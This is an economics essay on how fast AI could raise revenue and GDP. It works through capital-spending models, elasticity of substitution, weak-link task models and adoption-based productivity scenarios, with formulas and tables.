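So far, the forecast for 2026 has been close to correct. Anthropic's run rate has already risen ninefold in ten months, from $9 billion to $81 billion. But it grew fastest early in the year. The run rate passed $30 billion by April 6, according to company announcements collected by Willison (2026), and $65 billion by the end of July, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026). Over a full year, the run rate would have grown almost a hundredfold at its pace from January to early April, elevenfold at its pace from April to July, and 2.4-fold at its pace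 from August to October.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Growing tenfold in a year takes 78 percent growth every quarter. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company warns that run-rate growth will slow further, possibly sharply.

### How fast large companies have grown

Companies usually grow more slowly as they get larger. In late 2025, Epoch AI looked for American companies from the past fifty years that had grown as fast as OpenAI. Four had gone from less than $1 billion of revenue to more than $10 billion within three years: Google, Uber, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. OpenAI's growth up to that point was therefore unusual but not unprecedented.

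The next step, from about $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue, has taken much longer. Epoch found seven US companies that did it within a decade. Their median growth rate was 1.3-fold a year, and the fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. Outside the United States, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took five. Even doubling revenue in a year is rare at this size. Nvidia has done it twice, Gilead Sciences did it with a new hepatitis drug, and Cheniere did it during a spike in gas prices. Revenue at Gilead and Cheniere then leveled off and fell.

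OpenAI was projecting $100 billion in revenue for 2028, three years after passing $10 billion, and Epoch concluded that it would probably miss. A year later, Epoch's comparison with other companies looks less reliable. Anthropic earned less than $9 billion in 2025 and about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so its revenue has more than tripled, which no company on Epoch's list achieved at that size. OpenAI earned $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50 percent on the quarter before, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. It should reach its projection of about $30 billion for the whole year even if its revenue stays flat in the fourth quarter.

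The record does show that such growth can end suddenly, and OpenAI's two months of flat revenue may be an example. But the record covers individual companies, whose customers can leave for a competitor. If OpenAI's customers are moving to Google or Anthropic, total AI revenue could keep growing while OpenAI's stays flat.

Potential revenue can also be estimated from demand. Epoch's rough estimate assumes that AI makes people 10 percent more productive at all work that can be done remotely, and that AI companies collect a tenth of the gain. Such work accounts for perhaps a fifth of world GDP, or $22 trillion, so the gain would be $2.2 trillion and the revenue $220 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic already have annualized revenue of more than half that. Greenblatt's target of $600 billion in the United States, or $1.2 trillion worldwide, would require a productivity gain of about 55 percent on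 the same work. A smaller productivity gain would be enough if companies kept a larger share of it, but each dollar of revenue would then correspond to a smaller increase in GDP.

### What the investment implies

AI companies are already making spending commitments that depend on much higher revenue. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That is eleven years of revenue at its October run rate. The large technology firms that build most of the data centers have made similar commitments.

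In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, try to work out what firms investing in AI must believe. They use revealed preference, which infers people's beliefs from their choices. If these firms are not knowingly wasting money, they must expect AI to become productive enough for their investment to at least break even.

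The data are the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending ($ billions) | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Relative to US GDP (%) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

For comparison, investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s. The AI firms' percentages are approximate because they compare worldwide spending with American GDP and include spending on things like Amazon's warehouses. The 2026 forecast has held up well. In October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend a total of $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), compared with $690 billion for the same four in Wachter and Wachter's data. The 2027 figure is less certain because none of the firms had given formal guidance for that year, and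 Wachter and Wachter had to estimate it from contracts, leases and other commitments.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in the AI sector depends on its productivity and its capital, meaning its data centers and equipment:

AI output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

Firms keep adding capital until what the last dollar earns just covers its cost. Wachter and Wachter put that cost at 40 cents a year, with 25 cents for wear and obsolescence, since equipment lasts about four years, and 15 cents for the return that investors require. In this model, the amount of capital firms want is proportional to productivity. If productivity doubles, they want twice as much capital, and output doubles once they have it. We can therefore infer how much productivity growth firms expect from how fast their capital grows.

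To find the starting amount of capital, Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out. If a quarter wears out each year, the firms had $620 billion of capital. Now suppose that productivity jumps by a factor *g*. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, the firms must replace a year's wear on the old capital, expand to the new level, and then replace three years' wear on the larger amount:

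total spending = 620 × [0.25 + (*g* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *g*]

Actual and projected spending over those years adds up to $2,452 billion, which gives *g* = 2.69, so AI-sector productivity must rise about 2.7-fold for the spending to break even. The required return of 15 percent does not affect this result, because it applies equally before and after the jump. The 2027 spending estimate is uncertain, but it affects the result only moderately. If spending stayed at $755 billion that year, productivity would have to rise about 2.4-fold.

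The firms' required earnings follow from the same numbers. The jump requires about $1,050 billion of extra capital, which has to earn 40 cents per dollar each year, or $420 billion. Capital receives a third of the sector's output in the model, so annual output would have to rise by nearly $1.3 trillion. That is five times Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI's value added in the United States in 2025. Some of the increase could come from better advertising or other existing products, but most of the income that would justify the investment does not exist yet.

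### Three scenarios for 2030

Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50 percent chance. The three scenarios have zero, one or two of these additional jumps. In the table, the economy before the boom has a size of 100, and the AI sector's share is based on its output in the model.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI output | Total output | AI's share of output |
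|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | – | – | 3.1 | 100 | 3.1% |
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.4 | 105.4 | 8.0% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 22.8 | 119.7 | 19.0% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 61.3 | 158.2 | 38.7% |

Each jump multiplies AI output by about 2.7, while the rest of the economy stays the same size. AI therefore adds 5 to 58 percentage points to GDP by about 2030, on top of roughly 19 percent of ordinary growth. The probability-weighted average is about 26 points.

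These figures are effects on the level of output. Spread evenly over the seven years from 2024 to 2030, AI adds 0.8 points a year to growth in the moderate scenario, 2.8 in the transformative one and 8.3 in the singularity one. Growth would be faster toward the end of the singularity scenario, but going from 105 to 158 in three years is about 14 percent a year, still less than half the rate that counts as explosive. Output stays finite in this scenario, despite its name.

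The investment data supports only the first jump, which adds about 5 points of extra GDP. The 58-point figure also depends on the two 50 percent chances, which don't come from the firms' spending. Wachter and Wachter reasonably chose 50 percent to represent the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump happens, and they point to how widely forecasts of AGI vary.

The starting share of 3.1 percent is about twenty times Korinek and McKelvey's figure for 2023, because Wachter and Wachter count all the five firms' capital as AI capital, including warehouses and the computers that run web search.

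The moderate scenario doesn't depend on how much of the firms' 2022 capital was for AI. Suppose that only a tenth was, and that the other nine tenths stayed the same size. AI would start at 0.3 percent of output and its productivity would have to jump 18-fold, but the extra output would still be about 5 percent of GDP, because the firms would have added the same amount of capital. In the other scenarios, the size of the later jumps depends heavily on where one draws the boundary of the AI sector. With this narrower boundary, a second 18-fold jump would make the AI sector about as large as the entire economy was before the boom.

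Company leaders have made bolder predictions than those in any of the three scenarios. Amodei has described AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million additional workers, each producing $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. Reaching that output would take roughly three jumps after the first, one more than in the singularity scenario. Elon Musk has predicted that the economy will double in five or six years. Much smaller gains would be enough to justify the current investment.

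Wachter and Wachter use stock prices to project growth after 2030. Stock prices are so high relative to dividends that investors seem to expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year after inflation. If the AI sector grows at that rate through occasional 2.7-fold jumps, the chance of a jump is about 4 percent each year. As AI comes to dominate the economy, total growth also approaches about 7 percent a year, which implies long-run growth well below explosive rates. Using stock prices this way is the weakest step in the projection because it applies expectations about the whole stock market to the AI sector alone.

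### If the firms are wrong

The method shows what managers believe, and they may be mistaken. Wachter and Wachter compare the risk to the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers needed. If customers don't want much more AI, the firms will lose money on their data centers, and some may default on their debts. Investment would then fall, and growth would be lower than projected.

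A technology can succeed even when companies overbuild it. American railroads grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and companies later abandoned about 63 percent of the peak mileage. Output per person still nearly tripled over the railroad era, and most of the abandonment came decades later, after cars and highways had taken over. But railroads had decades to find uses for their track, while AI equipment lasts about four years, so much of today's equipment will be obsolete if demand arrives late.

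Some of the demand for data centers may also depend on the firms' investments in their own customers. Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Ehsan notes that Anthropic pays part of what they invest back to them for cloud services, which makes it hard to tell how much it would buy without their investment.

Competition could cause overinvestment even if every manager is right about the technology. When the winner of a race takes most of the market, each firm may invest as if it will win. Five firms could then together build five times the capacity the market needs.

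To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor in 2027. The productivity jump needed to justify each firm's spending is a factor of 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that even a firm planning only for itself must expect a large jump.

The test does not fully answer the objection. A firm that expects to take its rivals' customers can double its own sales without any growth in the sector, so what looks like higher productivity in the single-firm calculation could be a larger share of the same market. Wachter and Wachter accept that if some of the firms fail, less capital will be in use and GDP will grow less than in their scenarios.

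The true jump in productivity would instead be larger than 2.7-fold if firms with market power hold back investment to keep prices high, or if cautious managers invest less than they should.

The scenarios also depend on the model's assumption that AI output can be added directly to other output. A unit of AI output is then worth the same however much of it there is, and AI's share of GDP rises whenever AI produces more. Wachter and Wachter recognize that AI may instead need the rest of the economy to grow along with it, in which case its contribution would eventually hit a limit. They account for this only through the chance that the later jumps never happen. The price of AI has been falling quickly. If it keeps falling as output grows, the firms will have to sell far more AI to earn the same money, and AI's share of GDP could stay small even if the technology improves as much as they expect.

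## Why a fast-improving technology can stay a small part of GDP

When AI gets cheaper, people use more of it, but they may still spend less on it. If the price of a service halves and customers use three times as much, spending rises by half. If they use only 1.4 times as much, spending falls by 30 percent.

Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is roughly the percentage by which use of something rises, relative to everything else, when its relative price falls by 1 percent. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI output can stand in for any other output, which makes σ infinite. If σ is below 1, as seems likely from the record of earlier technologies, AI could improve enormously and still be a small part of GDP.

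### How a task's share of spending follows its price

A task-based model treats output as made from many tasks, each done by people or by machines. The usual way to combine the tasks keeps σ constant:

output = [a₁ × task₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂ × task₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

The *a*'s are fixed weights for how important each task is. Firms buy more of each task until a further dollar adds the same amount to output wherever they spend it. The quantity of a task, relative to total output, is then proportional to its relative price raised to the power −σ. Spending is price times quantity, so:

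share of spending ∝ price × price^(−σ) = price^(1−σ)

As a task gets cheaper, its share shrinks if σ is below 1, because the exponent is positive. The share grows if σ is above 1, because the exponent is negative, and stays the same if σ is exactly 1.

The table applies the formula to a technology that starts at 1 percent of total spending.

| σ | Increase in use after a 90% price fall | Share after a 90% price fall | Share after a 99.9% price fall |
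|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2-fold | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 10-fold | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 32-fold | 3.1% | 24% |
| 2 | 100-fold | 9.2% | 91% |

AI's recent growth seems to match one of the lower rows of the table. Each year, spending on running AI models grew about 2.45-fold and the quality-adjusted price of an answer fell by 94 percent, which would put σ at around 1.3. But the formula assumes the technology keeps doing the same tasks, and people have increasingly used AI for tasks it could not do before.

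If σ is below 1, falling prices reduce what people spend on the tasks AI already does, while each new task AI takes over adds to that spending. AI's share of GDP, measured by value added, rises only while the second effect is larger.

### The example of computers

Computing has already been through a long period of falling prices. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet by their figures, the return to owners of information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of value added in American private business during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

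Computers took over many new tasks in those years, which should have raised their share, but falling prices outweighed this effect, as they would if σ were well below 1. The growth figures are also consistent with a low σ. Jones observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They rely partly on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor, which averaged 0.3 in one large review and were between 0.4 and 0.7 in two recent papers. Those estimates also capture firms automating more tasks in response to prices, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower.

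### What unlimited software would be worth

A task that is still slow or scarce limits total output, no matter how cheap the other tasks become. Economists call such a task a weak link. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and nothing else changes. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term in the output formula shrinks to zero as its quantity goes to infinity. Each term's part of the sum equals that task's share of spending. If the unlimited tasks had a share *s*, the remaining sum is 1 − *s* of what it was, and output rises by this factor:

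output after ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

If the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else, σ, is 0.5, an infinite amount of software would multiply output by 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is software's current share of the economy. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so an infinite amount of free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

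The arithmetic is the same as for a journey. If one leg takes 2 percent of the travel time, covering it instantly makes the trip 2 percent faster. Cutting the travel time by half doubles the average speed, and cutting it by 99 percent makes the trip a hundred times as fast.

| Share of spending on unlimited tasks | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.2) | (σ = 0.3) | (σ = 0.5) | (σ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
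| 2% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The gains come late because output depends on the share of tasks still in limited supply. At σ = 0.5, output doubles each time that share halves. The first doubling requires unlimited supply of half the economy's tasks, while a later one requires only going from 98 to 99 percent. At σ = 0.3, even the last steps raise output far less. When σ is 1 or higher, unlimited supply of a single task would make output infinite.

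Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. If this work accounts for half of all labor income, or a third of GDP, as they assume, then an unlimited amount of it would raise GDP by about 19 percent. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the published version of Jones's essay gives the same 19 percent for a case in which AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result for this case when σ = 0.2.

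Infinite output in a third of the economy would produce a gain of only 19 percent. But if that gain arrived within ten years, it would add about 1.8 points a year to growth, nearly doubling the usual 2 percent.

The calculation also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labor in those jobs would double. With σ at 0.3 and capital unchanged, the total gain would then be about 48 percent. Some workers would need years to retrain, so the gain would probably start near the lower figure for idle workers and rise.

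### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the same kind of model to explain American growth since 1950. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, so they automate a task when the cost of using machines falls to the cost of using people. Because the two costs are equal at that point, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterward, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

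Their main equation is:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any improvement that affects all tasks equally. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline was at most −0.1 percent a year, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying 3.6 by capital's average share of 35 percent and adding the baseline (0.35 × 3.6 − 0.1) gives the actual growth in total factor productivity, about 1.2 percent a year.

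To estimate these terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines took over tasks. No statistics track this, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how much of each one machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of private business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

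Automation lets people concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at any task. With σ at 0.3, this effect adds 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4 percentage points, a year to the growth of labor productivity as the model measures it. That productivity grew by only 2.3 percent a year, which leaves −0.1 percentage points for the baseline.

The finding that people hardly improved excludes the gains from education, which the statistics count separately. Jones and Tonetti think today's college graduates would probably not be much better than those of 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

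They then imagine that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Because machine work keeps getting cheaper, the share formula implies that capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, compared with the actual 42 percent. The faster improvement of machines adds to TFP growth only in proportion to that share, so without new automation the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth.

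The share of lost growth is smaller in individual industries, partly because their data start only in 1987. It is 50 percent in retail and software and 20 percent in computer manufacturing, where machines improved at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

ChatGPT's judgments are the weakest part of this analysis. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated pace, machines' minimum lead over people in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. When Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.1 instead, automation still accounts for at least 57 percent of TFP growth. Their estimate of the minimum lead across industries also fell from 5 points in the January 2026 draft to 3 in the March draft.

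### When growth speeds up in the simulations

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output, which pays for more research. Research in the model uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so it becomes automated at the same pace.

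The loop has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, research spending must rise eightfold to keep the stock growing at the same rate.

In the first of two main simulations, AI continues the pattern of the past, and machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people throughout the economy. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant. (The January draft had 19 percent for 2060 and 4 percent for 2040, and critics often quote those figures.)

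In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, with a lead of 9.5 points. Jones calls this "Moore's Law everywhere," after the long trend of fitting more transistors onto a chip. Growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a newer version that Jones presented in May 2026, growth starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040.

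The dates in this simulation are better read as years after the change begins, because the simulated economy has been growing by more than 4 percent a year per person since 2020, well above the United States average.

Each simulation has three possible endings, depending on the last few tasks:

| Last tasks | Machines' share of income | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do everything | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
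| People always do 3% of tasks | Falls to zero | Falls to 0.5% a year |
| Human tasks keep shrinking but never quite disappear | Stays at about 36% | Depends on the strength of the feedback loop |

In the second ending, machines do 97 percent of tasks in unlimited amounts and earn almost nothing, so nearly all income goes to people doing the other 3 percent. AI's share of GDP, measured by the income machines earn, could therefore be negligible even in an economy that depends on AI for almost everything.

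If AI continues the historical pattern, the three paths look the same for about 75 years. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk about the January draft, reports that income takes roughly two centuries to become infinite on the path that ends in full automation.

The strength of the feedback loop is a single number, Φ (phi). It is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when a 1 percent increase in output pays for more research and better machines. If Φ is above 1, each round of the loop is larger than the last and growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate in the third ending:

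long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

Φ is 2.06 in the "Moore's Law everywhere" simulation and 0.95 in the slower one. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies that the economy eventually grows by 19 percent a year. That is far above any sustained growth on record, but the economy approaches that rate so slowly that it is still growing by less than 3 percent a year in the 2070s. The eventual rate is very sensitive to Φ, and would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.90 and 32 percent if it were 0.97.

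Weak links slow the faster simulation too. A simple equation with the same Φ and starting growth rate, but without separate tasks, reaches infinity in about 23 years. The full model takes about 40 years because people remain essential to output until machines have taken over nearly all their tasks.

Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect an outcome between them. Jones also expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, so the slow growth in the model does not come from pessimism about AI.

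### How fast the human remainder could shrink

Critics have mostly accepted the weak-link logic but questioned the pace of automation. One, writing on the blog Bayesian Investor in July 2026, expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest simulation. The model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many kinds of work. The critic expects robots to match typical workers at general physical labor around 2030. After that, people would no longer be the weak links, and limits such as energy supply would matter more than σ.

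Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for decades, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building or teaching kindergarten. The critic expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. They disagree mostly about when capable robots will arrive, and historical data cannot settle the disagreement.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has calculated how much the pace of automation matters. His formula, which he took from the economist Benjamin Jones, is the σ = 0.5 case with a limit on how good AI is at the tasks it does:

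productivity = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

Here ρ is the fraction of tasks that AI cannot do, and λ is how many times as productive as people AI is at the others. For AI to keep raising productivity, ρ must keep falling and λ must keep rising. If half of all tasks stay human, productivity can at most double. If AI stays only three times as productive as people, productivity can at most triple.

Barak's fast case starts from tests by METR, an organization that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. He assumes that this length doubles every six months and that tasks twice as long are half as common. The share of tasks not yet automated then halves every six months, so AI goes from doing half of an industry's tasks to 97 percent in two years. If AI also became ten times more productive each year, overall productivity would triple in the first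 year and reach 14 times its starting level by the end of the second.

METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, or perhaps as little as three months if only models released after 2024 are counted. With a three-month doubling time, the remainder would shrink to a sixteenth of its size each year.

But Barak considers the fast case unrealistic because it counts a task as automated as soon as AI can do it, while businesses may take years to adopt AI. It also applies results from software to all other work. He suggests the remainder might instead shrink by about 9 percent a year, and finds that gains on the scale of the Industrial Revolution could still arrive within one to two decades.

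The next table shows what different rates would mean at σ = 0.5 if AI did the automated tasks for free and the other inputs stayed fixed.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Time for the remainder to halve | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 40 years | 1.7% |
| 4.2% (computer manufacturing, 1987–2017) | 16 years | 4.4% |
| 9% (Barak's slower case) | 7 years | 10% |
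| 23% | 2.7 years | 30% |
| 75% (Barak's fast case) | 6 months | 300% |

If firms automate tasks at a constant rate, growth is constant, so growth accelerates only if that rate rises. Explosive growth would require firms to automate about 23 percent of the remaining tasks every year, more than thirteen times the historical average and over five times the rate in computer manufacturing. With σ at 0.3, automating 23 percent a year would produce growth of only about 12 percent.

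### Research aimed at the weak links

Among other objections, Dominic Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks together, whereas real firms would have strong incentives to direct research at whatever is holding back production. The share formula supports this objection. As automated tasks get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to the remaining tasks, so the reward for automating them keeps rising. In the model, high wages encourage firms to use machines they already have but do not steer research.

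The model also treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up research on AI in particular. Coey suggests that AI could make research more productive, slowing the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Either change would raise Φ, which is already close to the threshold of 1 in the slower simulation.

Another objection is that people often work with AI on a task. If better AI made them faster at the tasks that limit output, those tasks would hold the economy back less. The historical estimates offer little support for this objection, because they show human productivity at individual tasks barely improving. But those estimates depend on ChatGPT's automation rate. If the true rate were half as high, the upper limit on the baseline would rise from −0.1 to 1.1 percent a year, so people could have improved a good deal.

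Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. Nobody can tell from the objections alone how much sooner growth would accelerate.

### When AI takes over whole chains of work

Most task-based models let firms automate one task at a time, but real jobs bundle tasks that depend on each other. In *Workflows and Automation*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that doing one task can make a worker better at related ones. A lawyer who reads contracts may become better at negotiating them. If AI could read contracts but not negotiate them, the lawyer might keep reading some to stay good at negotiating.

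Automating the first few tasks in such a group therefore adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest adds much more, because firms can then hand the whole group to machines. Trammell, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), extends this to whole jobs. If machines learn from one another's experience, automating two jobs should have more than twice the effect of automating one.

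Handovers between people and AI could have a similar effect. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps and lets AI carry out several consecutive steps as a chain. Suppose AI can do six of seven steps but a person does the fourth, so work must pass from AI to the person and back. Once AI can do the fourth step tolerably well, the firm may automate all seven to avoid the handovers, even if the person is still better at that step. A small improvement in AI can then produce a large gain in productivity.

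In these models, the gains from automation are even more uneven than in the weak-link formula. AI could improve for years with little effect on output, then quickly take over entire jobs. This is a reason not to use the historical average of 1.7 percent a year as a guide to the later stages of automation. It also makes small gains today weak evidence of how large the gains will be once AI can do the missing steps.

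## Scenarios built from tasks, adoption and cost savings

Jones and Tonetti project growth from how fast machines took over work in the past. Most economists who estimate AI's effect on output instead estimate how much of today's work AI affects, how widely people use it and how much it saves them, and then multiply the three estimates. Korinek and colleagues apply this method in detail in their three scenarios.

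### What goes into the model

Korinek and colleagues divide work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as reviewing one contract. They describe AI with five inputs, and the table shows the values of these inputs in the middle scenario, "substantial change."

| Input | Meaning | Mid-2026 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* | Share of human tasks that AI affects, weighted by pay | 14% | 30% |
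| *d* (diffusion) | Share of the instances of those tasks that people do with AI | 10% | 40% |
| *a* | Cost saving on each such instance, in logarithms | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| *ψ* | Share of AI use that replaces a worker instead of assisting one | 75% | 75% |
| *ρ* | New human tasks for each task that AI takes over | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A saving of 0.45 in logarithms means that an instance costs about 36 percent less, so the same money buys about 57 percent more instances.

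The 14 percent comes from data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models at work. The average is 22 percent in management, professional, sales and office jobs (the model's "cognitive occupations") and 1 percent in all others. The 14 percent is probably too low, because assistance gets only half weight and tasks for which people rarely use Claude are excluded.

The 10 percent figure for diffusion is more of a judgment. In late 2025, a Census Bureau survey found that 18 percent of firms used AI and these firms employed 32 percent of workers. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower number because a firm that uses AI typically uses it for only a few tasks, and only some of the time.

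Estimates of the cost saving vary even more. Field trials and evidence from leading firms suggest 0.30 to 0.45, while an analysis of conversations with Claude suggested 1.6, which would cut costs by 80 percent. All three scenarios start with a value between 0.30 and 0.45.

The 2030 values are assumptions. An error in the 2026 measurements would change how fast the economy grows between 2026 and 2030 but would barely affect how much AI has raised output by 2030.

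### From cost savings to productivity

The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is approximately:

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

The 0.6 is labor's share of income. It is there because *m* is a share of human tasks, while TFP covers the whole economy, including work that machines already did before AI.

The formula follows from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity gets slightly cheaper, the whole economy's productivity rises by the percentage saving multiplied by the activity's share of total spending. Suppose an economy spends $1,000, of which $10 goes to contract reviews, and the cost of a review falls by 10 percent. The same reviews now cost $9, which frees $1 for other uses. Productivity rises by 10 percent of 1 percent, or 0.1 percent.

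People may respond by buying more reviews and less of something else. For a small price change, this switch adds almost nothing to the gain, because the last dollar they spent on each product was already worth about the same to them. Economists can therefore estimate the total gain without knowing how each industry would adjust. The theorem holds only in an efficient economy, where prices reflect costs, so monopolies or distorting taxes could make the true gain larger or smaller.

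In the substantial scenario at the start of 2030, AI affects 30 percent of human tasks, and people use it for 40 percent of their instances, so it does 12 percent of them. Labor's share of income is 60 percent, so these instances account for 7.2 percent of all spending before AI. Multiplying by the saving gives the gain:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent

The exact solution is 0.029. It is lower than the formula's result because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the share of spending on a task falls as the task gets cheaper. The formula's error grows with the size of the change. In the extreme scenario, the formula gives 0.144 and the exact solution is about 0.122.

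The formula is simple, so the accuracy of its result depends on the accuracy of its inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies a version of it to results from an experiment in which consultants, data analysts and managers worked with AI. The paper multiplies 19.9 percent of tasks by a productivity gain of 175.1 percent and a labor share of 57 percent to get a 20 percent gain over ten years.

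That result is too high even if the inputs are right. Hulten's theorem uses the cost saving, and a worker who becomes 175 percent more productive does each task at 36 percent of the original cost. The saving is therefore 1.01 in logarithms, instead of 1.75, which reduces the total gain to about 12 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be just under 10 percent.

### How the curves produce acceleration

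Korinek and colleagues assume that *m* and *d* each follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling:

share at time *t* = ceiling / (1 + e^(−speed × (*t* − midpoint)))

The ceiling for *m* is 62.4 percent, the share of workers in cognitive occupations, and the ceiling for *d* is 100 percent. Each curve's speed is the one that takes it from its mid-2026 value to the value assumed for 2030.

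AI's share of all human tasks is *m* × *d*. Each curve starts at the same value in every scenario, so the share always starts at 1.4 percent. Multiplying the two curves year by year gives the following paths.

| Share of tasks done with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
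| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Start of 2030 | 4.0% | 12% | 30% |

In the extreme scenario, the share rises by 5 percentage points in 2027, 10 in 2028 and 13 in 2029. GDP growth depends on these yearly increases, so it accelerates even though the share grows by a smaller factor each year (2.9, 2.3 and then 1.8). The share rises this quickly because people use AI for a growing fraction of a growing set of tasks. The saving on each instance also rises, from 0.45 in mid-2026 to 0.80 in 2030, when AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it does.

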